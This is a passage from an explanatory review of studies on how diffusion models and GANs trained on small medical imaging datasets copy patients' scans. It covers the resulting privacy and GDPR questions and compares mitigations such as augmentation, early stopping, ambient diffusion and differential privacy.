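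The brain correlations are high partly because Akbar and colleagues cut three-dimensional scans into slices, and neighbouring slices of one brain are nearly identical. The smaller set has 23,478 slices, or 75 per patient. It therefore has a good chance of containing a slice at about the same height as any new one, which raises the new slice's highest correlation even without copying. Near-identical slices also make copying more likely, as repeated images do, so it is hard to say how much more the models copied brains than chests. The comparison between the two generators is more reliable because both trained on the same slices.

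But the diffusion model's outputs also correlated more strongly than StyleGAN's with held-out images, which neither model could have copied. Some of its lead on the training images must therefore come from something other than copying, perhaps from outputs that look more like an average brain. Since Akbar and colleagues set no cut-off for a copy, we can't tell from their averages how many outputs were copies.

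### Counting the copies of heart scans

Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues (2023) counted copies in *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis*. They trained Khader and colleagues' model on 242 small blocks from heart CT scans, each block surrounding a plaque (a deposit in an artery wall). They generated 1,000 new blocks and used an embedding to find the closest output to each training block. Two people then looked at each pair and agreed on whether it was a copy, counting flipped and rotated versions. The model had copied 59% of the training blocks. A second model, trained on 904 knee MRI scans, generated 3,600 outputs, and 33% of a random sample of 150 pairs were copies.

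In a later, larger study, *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025) tested two widely used latent diffusion models, MedDiff (the same model as before) and one from the medical software library MONAI. Each model generated as many outputs as it had training images.

| Scans | Training images | Model | Copied share of training images | Copied share of outputs |
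|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT | 242 | MedDiff | 43.8% | 91.7% |
| Heart CT | 242 | MONAI | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | MedDiff | 40.2% | 76.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | MONAI | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | MedDiff | 24.8% | 37.3% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | MONAI | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | MONAI | 32.6% | 54.5% |

These rates are very high, and the chest X-rays stand out because 10,000 images would have been more than enough to avoid such rates in most of the experiments with photographs. However, the 242 heart blocks came from only 51 patients, the 1,000 brain scans from 443 and the 10,000 X-rays from 2,587. Several images of one patient may be similar enough to act partly as repeats.

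The models also copied some images more often than others. About 222 of MedDiff's 242 heart outputs were copies. If these had been spread at random over the training blocks, they would have covered about 146 blocks, but they covered only 106. This may also explain why the 2023 experiment found 59% rather than nearly 100%, even with 1,000 outputs.

### How many of these were false alarms?

Dar and colleagues didn't check every pair by eye this time, so their counts depend on an automatic cut-off. They set it with held-out scans:

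1. Train an embedding on the dataset itself, as in the 2023 study.
2. For each training image, find the held-out image with the most similar embedding.
3. Set the cut-off so that 5% of these pairs exceed it.
4. Count a training image as copied if its closest output exceeds the cut-off.

If a model produced only new scans, and as many of them as there were held-out scans, about 5% of the training images would still count as copied. For the heart, however, there were 242 outputs and only 58 held-out blocks. About four times as many chances could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as

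1 − 0.95^(242/58) ≈ 19%.

The knee scans have the same problem, but a check by eye suggests that it doesn't explain away a good part of the result. One person labelled 100 random pairs for each combination of model and dataset, except MedDiff's brain scans, which were too distorted to judge. For MedDiff's heart scans, the cut-off caught 97.6% of the copies and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the other pairs. For MONAI's, it caught 88.4% and wrongly flagged 5.3%. Correcting for both kinds of error changes the share of training blocks that were copied from 43.8% to about 41% for MedDiff, and from 40.5% to about 42% for MONAI.

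For brains and chests, Dar and colleagues also measured false alarms directly by comparing the MONAI outputs with real images that the model hadn't trained on. The model couldn't have copied these images, so every match was a false alarm.

| Scans | Outputs | Training images flagged | Images not used in training flagged | Outputs flagged as copies of training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 500 | 20.8% | 1.2% | 48.8% |
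| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 31.5% | 2.2% | 49.4% |
| Brain MRI | 2,000 | 49.7% | 4.6% | 49.5% |
| Chest X-ray | 5,000 | 21.0% | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 32.7% | 5.9% | 54.7% |
| Chest X-ray | 20,000 | 46.0% | 9.5% | 54.3% |

False alarms became more common as the number of outputs grew, but remained far rarer than matches with training images. When the model generated four times as many images, the share of training images that were copied more than doubled, while the share of outputs that were copies hardly changed.

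Radiologists then graded a random selection of the MONAI copies as not a copy, a copy with small structural differences, or an exact copy apart from changes such as flipping and contrast. Of 25 heart copies, two experts each graded one as not a copy, and they graded 16 and 22 as exact. Of 50 chest X-rays, each expert graded six as not a copy, but they graded only 6 and 13 as exact. The rest of the X-ray copies mostly lacked small vessels or foreign objects that were in the original.

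So "copy" means rather different things in the two datasets. If the graded samples are typical, exact copies made up roughly 53% to 73% of the MONAI model's heart outputs, but only 7% to 14% of its chest X-rays. The line between the grades is also unclear. Of the same 25 brain copies, one expert called none exact and the other called 12 exact.

### Training for longer on more scans

A larger dataset helps less if the model also trains for longer. Dar and colleagues trained MONAI models on datasets of different sizes, using either the same number of passes through each dataset or the same number of training steps. With equal passes, each image came up equally often, whereas with equal steps, images in larger datasets came up less often. Each cell gives the share of training images that were copied, then the share of outputs that were copies.

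| Scans | Training images | Same number of passes | Same number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 14.3%, 24.8% | 28.4%, 47.6% |
| Brain MRI | 2,000 | 12.8%, 29.8% | 8.6%, 16.4% |
| Brain MRI | 5,000 | 7.4%, 32.4% | 4.2%, 20.3% |
| Chest X-ray | 5,000 | 54.7%, 68.6% | 54.7%, 68.6% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 33.2%, 51.4% | 11.2%, 13.9% |
| Chest X-ray | 20,000 | 17.7%, 39.9% | 5.7%, 9.8% |

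With 5,000 X-rays, both methods train for 100,000 steps. The same number of passes through 10,000 X-rays takes 200,000 steps, so the row for 10,000 X-rays shows the effect of doubling the training time. The copied share of outputs rose from 13.9% to 51.4%. Picture quality is unlikely to have improved much, because in a separate run on X-rays, FID stopped improving after about 33,000 steps, while the number of copied images kept growing.

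With the number of training passes fixed, larger datasets reduced each image's risk of being copied but increased the total number copied, from 143 to 368 for brain images and from about 2,700 to 3,500 for chest images. Part of the increase comes from the larger number of outputs. Still, a hospital that doubles its dataset and trains proportionally longer may expose more scans in total.

Dar and colleagues conclude that latent diffusion models copy more than other generators, and their results for GANs support this. On chest X-rays, radiologists rated a GAN's images nearly as good as the diffusion model's, but the check flagged only 4.5% of the GAN's outputs, fewer than the false-alarm rate would predict. The tests on small GANs with poor pictures are weaker evidence that GANs copy less.

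The results for a third kind of generator don't fit the conclusion. This model compresses each scan into a grid of codes, and a transformer learns to predict the codes one by one. It copied 49.6% of the heart blocks, 58.3% of the knee scans and 40.2% of the brain scans, more than either diffusion model in all three cases. Its chest X-rays contained no real copies, but they were also poor in quality.

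### Forty-five copies among 50 head scans

In *RELICT-NI*, Aydin, Koch and colleagues (2025) found a similar rate of copying in CT scans of the whole head. They trained a latent diffusion model on 774 scans of 387 patients with bleeding in the brain. Each patient had two scans taken within 24 hours, which probably made copying more likely. They paired each of 50 outputs with its nearest training scan by pixel distance. Two senior raters scored the similarity of each pair and judged 45 of the 50 outputs to be copies.

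The researchers then looked for an automatic test that agreed with the raters. They divided an output's distance to the nearest training scan by its average distance to the 50 nearest, much as *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* had done. When they measured distance with an embedding from a network trained on medical scans, this ratio was at most 0.11 for the copies and at least 0.39 for the others. Pixel distance and SSIM also separated the two groups perfectly. With a cut-off of 0.25, the embedding test flagged 905 of another 1,000 outputs.

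Perfect separation is less impressive when the smaller group has only five scans, especially as the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same 50 scans. But the gap between 0.11 and 0.39 is wide, and the rate in the larger batch was almost the same.

In the second half of the study, Aydin and colleagues trained a GAN on 1,782 scans of the arteries at the base of the brain, and the raters judged 5 of 50 outputs to be copies. No measure could reliably pick out those five. The best one compared the outlines of the arteries in the generated and training scans. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of copies caught and the share of non-copies correctly passed.

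The true number of copies may well be higher than five. The raters compared each output only with its nearest training scan by pixel distance, and the other measures gave different training scans for all 50 outputs. For the head CTs, the measures had given the same scan for 47 of 50 outputs. When the results differ this much between measures, raters should check several candidate scans for each output.

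### How strong are the reports of no copying?

Other studies have looked for copies of medical images and found none. Some of their checks could hardly have found any.

Eckardt, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples in developing acute myeloid leukemia*, trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for small datasets, on microscope images of bone marrow. For one rare leukaemia, they had one image from each of 51 patients. To check for copying, they took six outputs of each type, computed their SSIM with every real image of that type and reported the median. The median for the rare leukaemia was 0.24, which they took as evidence that the synthetic images were unique.

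The median SSIM across all pairs can't reveal copying. Six outputs and 51 real images make 306 pairs. If all six outputs were perfect copies, six pairs would have an SSIM of 1, but the other 300 would compare different patients, so the median would hardly change. Copying raises the highest score for each output, so that is the number to report.

Eckardt and colleagues also displayed an output of each type beside the real images with the highest SSIM, and the pictures looked clearly different. They compared all the synthetic images with all the real ones using a general-purpose embedding. For the rare leukaemia, the smallest distance was 2.46 and the median was 4.95. An exact copy would have a distance of zero, so this is some evidence against exact copies. But without the distances between real images, we can't tell whether 2.46 is unusually close. Even if all six of the outputs checked by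 SSIM were new, the copied share could still be as high as 39%.

Haberl and colleagues searched more thoroughly, comparing every synthetic bone scan with every training scan and reporting the most similar pairs. The highest multi-scale SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several sizes, was 0.89. The lowest mean squared difference between pixels was 144. If the pixel values run from 0 to 255, that is a distance of about 0.047 on a 0-to-1 scale. This would be below 0.05, the first cut-off for CIFAR-10 in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*.

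That cut-off mostly caught blue skies, and a bone scan is mostly empty background, so the small distance doesn't prove copying either. The comparison lacks a baseline, although Haberl and colleagues had 3,210 later scans from the same hospital that the generator hadn't trained on. If some of these also reached 0.89 when compared with a training scan, the closest synthetic scan would be unremarkable. Widespread copying was already unlikely with a GAN trained on over 9,000 patients, and their conclusion that there were no exact copies is probably right. But the evidence doesn't justify their description of the scans as "fully anonymized". They concede later in the paper that no method can guarantee that nobody will reconstruct a patient's data from synthetic images.

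Lai, Mascalchi and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Brain MRI with StyleGAN2-ADA*, trained the same kind of GAN as Eckardt and colleagues on brain slices from 1,000, 2,000 and 3,227 people. They searched 50,000 outputs for the closest matches to the training images and showed the two training images with the highest similarity, each beside its four nearest outputs. None of these outputs looked like a copy, but they ran this check only on the model trained on all 3,227 images, which was the least likely to copy.

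Lai and colleagues also computed an "authenticity" score for all three models. It measures how often a real image's nearest neighbour, in a pool with equal numbers of real and synthetic images, is another real image. If a synthetic image is closer, the real image counts as memorised. The score was 98% for every size of training set, and they conclude that the model preserves privacy even when it trains on few images.

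A perfect generator would score only about 50%, because if its outputs were like new real images, a real image's nearest neighbour would be synthetic about half the time. A score of 98% therefore means the outputs are unusually far from the real images. This is consistent with Lai and colleagues' separate finding that the outputs covered only a small part of the variety in real brains. The score is decent evidence against widespread copying, but it is high partly because the generator failed to produce many kinds of brain. The remaining 2% would be about 20 people in the smallest training set, and only inspecting those pairs could show whether they were copies.

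None of these three studies ignored a copy it had found. All three used GANs, which seem to copy less than diffusion models, so their generators may well be safe. But a hospital with 51 patients can't rely on a median, or on a check of a model trained on thousands.

### What does a near-copy give away?

A near-copy of a scan usually has no name on it, so it doesn't identify anyone by itself. Dar and colleagues describe several ways someone could still trace it to a patient. Some scans have the patient's details printed on the image, and a generator could reproduce them. Demographic information in public datasets could narrow down who the patient is. A model trained on repeated scans of one person could also learn patterns specific to that person.

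The most direct way to identify a patient from a near-copy is to compare it with another scan of the same person. In a 2022 study cited by Dar and colleagues, Packhäuser and colleagues trained a network to tell whether two chest X-rays show the same patient. It could match X-rays taken on different dates even if the patient's condition had changed. Suppose someone has an old X-ray of a coworker and downloads a hospital's synthetic X-rays. If the network matches the old X-ray to a synthetic one, they learn that the coworker was probably a patient at that hospital.

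A match can also reveal a diagnosis. Everyone in Aydin and colleagues' training set of head scans had suffered bleeding in the brain, so recognising a person in one of the 905 flagged outputs would also reveal that person's diagnosis. The same is true of generators that produce images of a requested disease, because the disease label comes with the image.

Small errors in a copy may not protect the patient's privacy. The radiologists who graded the heart copies found that the plaque sometimes differed from the original, while the surrounding anatomy stayed the same. A matching network could still use the anatomy to link the copy to the patient, and the person using the network might then draw a false conclusion about the patient's disease from the altered plaque.

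Patients with unusual scans may face the greatest risk. Fernandez, Pinaya and colleagues (2024), in *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI*, compared synthetic outlines of brain structures with their nearest training examples and concluded that their model hadn't memorised them, though they admit that the criteria for memorisation, including their own, are subjective. But the synthetic tumours were closer to the training examples than the synthetic healthy anatomy was. A tumour's shape and position are more distinctive than the layout of a healthy brain.

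An average risk can hide such patients. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* describes a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Moritz Knolle and colleagues, who attacked AI models trained on seven kinds of medical data. Earlier studies had measured the average risk across all patients, but Knolle's team measured the risk to each one. According to Imperial College London, where some of the team work, standard evaluations can miss serious risks to individuals, particularly those from underrepresented groups. The measured risks may not fully apply to image generators, but averages can mislead there too. If a generator copies 1% of its training images, the average risk is fairly low even though the patients in that 1% are exposed.

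### When do synthetic scans fall outside the GDPR?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about anyone who can be identified, directly or indirectly, but not anonymous information. Whether information is anonymous depends on all the means of identification that somebody is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Training a generator on patients' scans falls under the GDPR because the scans are personal data, but there is dispute about whether the generated images are personal data too.

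The argument for treating synthetic scans as anonymous is that they show no real patient. Eckardt and colleagues call them a "privacy-compliant alternative" that institutions can share, because they imitate the features of a group of patients without copying anyone. The argument is good if the generator does avoid copying patients, but the heart and head scans show that generators can fail badly at this.

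The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that anyone could extract their personal data from the model itself or obtain it, even by accident, by using the model. Regulators are to judge each case separately, and can consider tests of whether the model reproduces its training data.

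The heart models would have great difficulty meeting this standard, since at least 83% of their ordinary outputs were near-copies. Even for a better model, finding no near-copies in a few hundred outputs wouldn't show that it meets the standard, because the check would only show that near-copies are probably a small share of all outputs, while the Board's standard applies to every person.

The argument that a near-copy without a name isn't personal data has some support from the EU Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The court ruled that data with the names removed can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people concerned. The hospital can easily identify the patient in a near-copy because it has the original. A research group that receives the synthetic scans under contract, and has no other scans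 to compare them with, perhaps can't. If the hospital publishes the scans online, someone who has another scan of the patient may download them.

A sensible rule is to treat a near-copy like the original scan with the name removed. If the hospital could lawfully publish the original in that form, a copy does little extra harm. The knee, brain and chest scans in the experiments, for example, came from public datasets. But hospitals usually turn to synthetic scans because they can't publish the originals, and in that case they shouldn't publish near-copies either. Even with the public datasets, Dar and colleagues offer their synthetic images only to people who can show that they already have access to the real ones.

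The privacy risk also depends on whether a hospital shares images or the generator. Before releasing 10,000 synthetic scans, a hospital can compare every one with its 300 training scans, so it doesn't need to estimate the copied share from a sample. The search can miss a copy, but it covers every image the hospital releases. If the hospital releases the generator, other people can keep producing images that nobody has checked. In Dar and colleagues' brain experiment, 500 outputs contained apparent copies of about 21% of the training images, and 2,000 outputs about 50%.

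## What reduces copying when no more images can be had?

A hospital with a few hundred scans of a rare condition usually can't collect more. But the hospital can still change what the generator is trained on, how and for how long it is trained, and which of its outputs are shared. Several of these changes greatly reduce copying with a thousand or more images, but help much less with 200 or 300.

### Flipped and rotated training images

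Augmentation means training on altered versions of each image as well as the original. On every pass through the data, Dar and colleagues gave each scan a 50% chance of being flipped and a 50% chance of being rotated by up to 5 degrees. Each table cell gives the share of training images that the model copied, then the share of outputs that were copies.

| Scans | Training images | Model | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
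|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT | 242 | MedDiff | 43.8%, 91.7% | 40.1%, 72.7% |
| Heart CT | 242 | MONAI | 40.5%, 83.1% | 36.0%, 76.3% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | MedDiff | 40.2%, 76.1% | 27.7%, 36.0% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | MONAI | 48.2%, 87.4% | 27.1%, 61.5% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | MedDiff | 24.8%, 37.3% | 8.7%, 9.3% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | MONAI | 30.8%, 51.0% | 6.3%, 6.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | MONAI | 32.6%, 54.5% | 5.6%, 7.3% |

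The 5.6% of generated X-rays still flagged as copies is close to the false-alarm rate, since the same check flagged 5.9% of X-rays that the model hadn't trained on. Some of the flagged outputs did resemble particular patients' X-rays, but with a wire missing or a printed letter blurred.

Augmentation barely reduced copying in the heart models. The ideal denoiser for an augmented set still produces only flipped and rotated versions of the same patients' scans. Augmentation therefore mainly delays copying, by giving the network more distinct images to learn, and with 242 small blocks the delay was evidently too short.

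Some of the remaining copies of heart images were flipped or rotated. Plain SSIM would miss these, so anyone who adds augmentation and then searches for copies with plain SSIM will overestimate how much the augmentation reduced copying.

Augmentation can also make the images worse. The augmented MONAI model kept its quality on knee images, but MedDiff's knee images became very poor and the brain scans looked unrealistic. Part of the large drop in copying for brain scans may therefore come from bad images that don't resemble any patient's scan. Flips can teach a model the wrong anatomy, since a mirrored chest X-ray has the heart on the wrong side.

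### Stopping earlier

Copying starts late in training, so stopping early can prevent it. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, tested this with a very large network of about 500 million parameters. They trained it on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and, at regular intervals, used the ratio rule to count copies among 32,768 outputs. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the outputs for the largest set and 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped training the 16,384-image model at the onset of copying, 0% of its outputs were copies and its FID was at its best, 5.4.

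The early-stopped models had learned general features of faces. Favero and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces, then generated images from both using the same starting noise. Before copying began, the two models produced nearly identical faces. With further training, each model's images became more like its own training set.

Stopping training early to avoid copying harms the output more when there are fewer images. In an experiment with artificial strings built from layered rules, models with moderate training sets had learned only the lowest-level rules when copying began. Bonnaire and colleagues' timings for small images of faces imply that a model trained on fewer than roughly 330 starts copying before it produces good pictures.

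FID is a poor guide to when to stop. It swung irregularly during training on the heart and brain scans, while the number of copied scans kept rising. The loss on held-out images is not reliable either. It turned upwards at the onset of copying in Favero and colleagues' experiments, but in Sule and colleagues' ImageNet models it kept falling even when most outputs were copies. It is safer to count the copies:

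1. Save the network at regular intervals, and more often near the start, because copying can begin within a few thousand steps.
2. Generate the same number of images from each saved version, and find the nearest training image for each one, including flipped and rotated versions.
3. Set the cut-off with held-out images, and count the outputs that exceed it.
4. Choose the version with the best pictures among those that exceed the cut-off no more often than held-out images do.
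5. Check the chosen version again with new outputs.

The last step matters because the best result among many versions is partly luck. *Controlling Polar Exposure to Delay Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) builds this into a formal rule. It allows up to 100 saved versions, generates 5,000 new outputs from each and computes an upper confidence limit on the share that the copy detector would flag. The limit gets stricter as the number of versions grows. If no outputs are flagged, it is

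1 − (δ/M)^(1/5000),

where M is the number of versions and δ is the accepted risk of choosing one that exceeds the limit. With δ = 5%, the limit is 0.06% for a single version and 0.11% for ten. The paper uses a budget of 5% flagged outputs as an example, which would be far too loose for patient scans, since it allows 500 flagged images in a release of 10,000. The limit also says nothing about copies that the detector misses.

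### Using a smaller network

Dar and colleagues also trained MONAI models of three sizes. The small, medium and large versions had 68, 191 and 442 million parameters for the three-dimensional scans, and 25, 171 and 270 million for the X-rays. Each cell again gives the share of training images that were copied, then the share of outputs that were copies.

| Scans | Training images | Small | Medium | Large |
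|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT | 242 | 37.2%, 79.8% | 38.8%, 85.5% | 35.1%, 76.0% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 21.9%, 34.5% | 48.3%, 87.4% | 45.8%, 90.0% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 13.4%, 15.9% | 30.6%, 45.9% | 27.2%, 44.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 5.1%, 6.0% | 32.6%, 54.5% | 30.9%, 51.3% |

The small network copied much less on three of the four datasets, and on X-rays its rate was no higher than the false-alarm rate. On the heart scans, network size made no clear difference. The medium heart model copied 38.8% of the blocks in this comparison but 40.5% in the main experiment, so differences of a few points are probably noise. The small improvement from augmentation on heart scans is therefore also less certain.

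Part of the small networks' advantage may be an effect of early stopping. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, narrower networks took longer, by the same factor, both to make good pictures and to start copying. A small network trained for the usual number of steps may therefore be at an earlier stage of learning. If so, it would lose some of its advantage by the time its pictures were as good as a larger network's.

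### Training partly on noisy images

Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, change what the network can learn at high noise. They use a technique called ambient diffusion, which trains a network to predict clean images from noisy examples. They pick a noise level σₙ and make one noisy version of each training image,

xₙ = x + σₙ · ε,

which stays the same throughout training. Above σₙ the network trains only on these noisy versions, and below σₙ it trains on the clean images as usual.

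To see how a network can learn to predict clean images it never receives, suppose training adds more noise to xₙ until the total noise level is σ, which gives y. The noisy version xₙ already contains a known fraction of that noise, so on average it lies that fraction of the way from the clean image to y. The penalty is therefore

‖(1 − σₙ²/σ²) · D(y) + (σₙ²/σ²) · y − xₙ‖².

With σₙ = 1 and σ = 2, the fraction is 1/4. If a pixel of y is 8 and the network's answer is 4, the first two terms add up to 5, and training compares that with the pixel's value in xₙ. (The published version also rescales the images.)

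Random noise has no pattern that a network can compress, so the noisy versions are harder to memorise than the originals. Even if the network memorised them perfectly, it would not have enough information to recover the originals exactly. The network can still learn fine detail from the clean images at low noise.

Shah and colleagues trained models on small sets of portraits from FFHQ and on CIFAR-10. They compared outputs with training images using DINOv2 and set the similarity threshold for an exact copy at 0.9 for faces and 0.95 for CIFAR-10.

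| Pictures | Training images | Copies, standard training | Copies, ambient diffusion | FID, standard | FID, ambient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 300 | 47.9% | 29.9% | 16.21 | 15.05 |
| Faces | 1,000 | 33.9% | 7.5% | 12.26 | 11.30 |
| Faces | 3,000 | 0.46% | 0.42% | 6.42 | 6.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 56.6% | 9.6% | 25.10 | 23.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 43.4% | 26.3% | 10.46 | 10.36 |

Most remedies reduce copying but worsen FID, whereas here FID mostly improved. This is more impressive than it looks, because copying can itself improve FID. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) reports that FID improved as more copies were added to a set of images. So a slightly worse FID after another remedy doesn't necessarily mean worse pictures.

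Training on noisy images alone reduced copying further, to 10.6% with 300 faces, but the FID rose to 27.92. Ambient diffusion is a good compromise, though nearly a third of its outputs were still above the threshold for an exact copy.

If σₙ is too low, the model trains almost normally, and if it is too high, the range of noise levels that uses clean images becomes wide enough for the model to copy from them. For 300 faces, values between 0.4 and 4 worked well. These values overlap with the middle range of noise where Dodson and colleagues located the copying in a CIFAR-10 model.

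Ambient diffusion did little to reduce copying triggered by captions. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned pictures, it lowered the average similarity to the nearest training image only from 0.378 to 0.373. Methods that act on the text lowered it to 0.319 and 0.208, and adding ambient diffusion brought those figures to 0.308 and 0.192. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that ambient diffusion has no privacy guarantee.

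### Blending neighbouring images

The ideal denoiser copies training images because, at low noise, it gives nearly all the weight to one of them. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* changes the target so that several images keep some weight.

One of its methods, temperature smoothing, divides the exponents in the weights by a number T. The earlier example had two one-pixel images, 0 and 10, and a noisy value of 4 at σ = 1. The weight on 10 is exp(−10) times the weight on 0, so the ideal answer is almost exactly 0. With T = 10, the ratio becomes exp(−1), the weights on 0 and 10 are 0.73 and 0.27, and the answer is 2.7. In practice, the target is a weighted average of a training image's nearest neighbours, and T rises as the noise falls.

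The other method, noise unconditioning, removes the picture's noise level from the network's inputs. In the resulting formula, each training image gets a weight based on the noise level that would best fit its distance from the picture. Distant images lose weight more slowly than before, which delays the collapse onto one image but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

Standard training on the 1,200 pictures of cats and caracals gave mostly replicas, but the sample pictures from both methods included new animals. One output of temperature smoothing had a caracal's face with short ears and grey fur. Blending is a success for these animal pictures, but a blend of two patients' scans could show anatomy that no patient has.

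The paper measured the loss of quality on full-sized datasets, where there is little copying to prevent. On CIFAR-10, noise unconditioning worsened FID against test images from 6.56 to 7.34. Strong temperature smoothing over 100 neighbours raised it to 51.08 when the neighbours were the closest images in pixel distance, but only to 7.98 when they were selected using a pretrained network. Averaging pictures that have only similar pixels in common gives bad targets. With 300 training images, even the nearest neighbours may be too different to blend well.

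### Adding velocity and acceleration

Higher-order Langevin dynamics, or HOLD, changes how noise enters the picture. An ordinary diffusion model adds noise to the pixels directly. In the third-order version of HOLD, every pixel value x also has a velocity v and an acceleration a, which start as random numbers. Noise enters only through the acceleration:

- change in x = γ₁ · v
- change in v = −γ₁ · x + γ₂ · a
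- change in a = −γ₂ · v − ξ · a + noise

The constants γ₁, γ₂ and ξ control how strongly the pixels, velocity and acceleration affect one another. During generation, the network's corrections act on the acceleration and reach the pixels only through the velocity. Sterling, Bugallo and Tirer (2026), in *Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics*, prove that this filters out rapid changes in the corrections. A sudden pull towards one training image therefore has less effect.

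They trained ordinary, second-order and third-order models on 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 small greyscale faces, using Bonnaire and colleagues' network design, and applied the ratio rule to 1,024 outputs. At every size, copying began later and stayed lower as the order increased, while FID remained similar. With 2,048 faces and 2 million training steps, most of the ordinary model's sample pictures were identical or very close to training faces, while most of the second-order model's looked quite different from the training faces. Results were similar on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. HOLD needs slightly more memory, and picture quality starts to decline above the fourth order.

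Sterling and colleagues also argue, using approximations, that HOLD keeps the outputs from collapsing onto the training images. That claim seems too strong, because an exact reversal of a diffusion process recovers the images it started from, so a HOLD model that learned its task perfectly would still copy. The experiments support the weaker claim that HOLD models learn to copy more slowly. Like ambient diffusion and score smoothing, HOLD still needs testing on medical scans.

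### Discarding near-copies

A filter checks the finished outputs and discards those too close to a training image. It needs no retraining and doesn't make the remaining images worse, but it may require generating many outputs. If the check flags 91.7% of them, as it did for MedDiff's heart scans, a hospital has to generate about 12,000 scans to keep 1,000.

Filters also work badly on generators that copy heavily. Dar and colleagues checked MedDiff's heart scans by eye and found that the filter caught 97.6% of copies and wrongly discarded 6.9% of the other scans. Suppose a filter with those rates is applied to 1,000 outputs, 900 of which are copies. About 22 copies get through, along with 93 of the 100 new scans, so 19% of the filtered set is still copies. If only 5% of the outputs were copies, the same filter would leave about 0.1%. It therefore makes sense to reduce copying during training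 and then filter.

*Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency* (2025) proposes three requirements for such filters. A filter should flag images that contain information from training patients, pass real images of patients who were not in the training set, and flag the same images when retrained with a different random seed. If the flagged images change with each retraining, an image could pass by luck.

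Even an accurate filter removes only the kind of similarity it measures. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) examined synthetic datasets for face recognition, including one whose makers had removed outputs too similar to training images. A face recognition model matched almost every synthetic face to the person in at least one training photograph. Some of these matches may be coincidental, since a large training set gives each face many chances to match. But a general similarity check can miss a real person's face when the pose or background is new.

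Synthetic images can also leak information about private training images without resembling them. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) tested a method that uses synthetic images to pass one image classifier's knowledge to another. The first classifier had memorised deliberately mislabelled private images. Some synthetic images looked completely different from these but still transferred what it had memorised to the second classifier. This is a particular risk when a classifier trained on private data supplies the labels. In the same study, images that a fine-tuned diffusion model generated from text alone let an attacker do little better than guess at random.

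If a hospital filters a generator's images but also releases the generator, the memorised scans are still in its parameters. *SoK* (2025), a survey of synthetic image generation, distinguishes between releasing a generator, its images and a classifier trained on them, because each allows different attacks and needs different defences. The hospital could instead train a second generator only on the filtered images and release that one, an approach that Dar and colleagues attribute to Fernandez and colleagues. The second generator can't copy a scan that the filter removed, but it can copy one that the filter missed, and its images may be worse.

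### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one training image can affect the result. Let M be the whole training procedure, including its random choices, and let X and X′ be two training sets that differ by one image. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, any event, such as the generator producing a recognisable copy of your scan, is at most 2.7 times as likely as it would be if your scan had never been in the training set. With ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak. The guarantee still holds if the hospital releases the generator. But it covers one image, so a patient with several scans in the training set has weaker protection unless the procedure treats them as a unit.

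The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each training step. It calculates how each image in the batch would adjust the network, shrinks any adjustment gᵢ longer than a limit C, and adds random noise Z before averaging over the B images in the batch:

adjustment = (1/B) · ( Σ shrunk gᵢ + Z ).

Private training must add enough noise to hide any one image's contribution, however many images there are. The noise matters less when it is averaged over a large batch. *Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* (2025) describes private diffusion training with batches of 4,096 handwritten digits. A hospital with 300 scans can use at most 300 per batch, so the same noise is about 14 times larger after averaging. Larger networks also need more noise in total.

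Training from scratch with DP-SGD can fail completely. In *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025), a diffusion model trained this way on animal photographs produced nothing that resembled an animal's face. Its FID was 286.7, worse than that of a model trained only on blurred versions of the photographs. The paper proposes treating the blurred versions as public and protecting only the detail, which gave better pictures. For medical scans, that would help only if the blurred scans were not sensitive, but a blurred scan can still show a large tumour.

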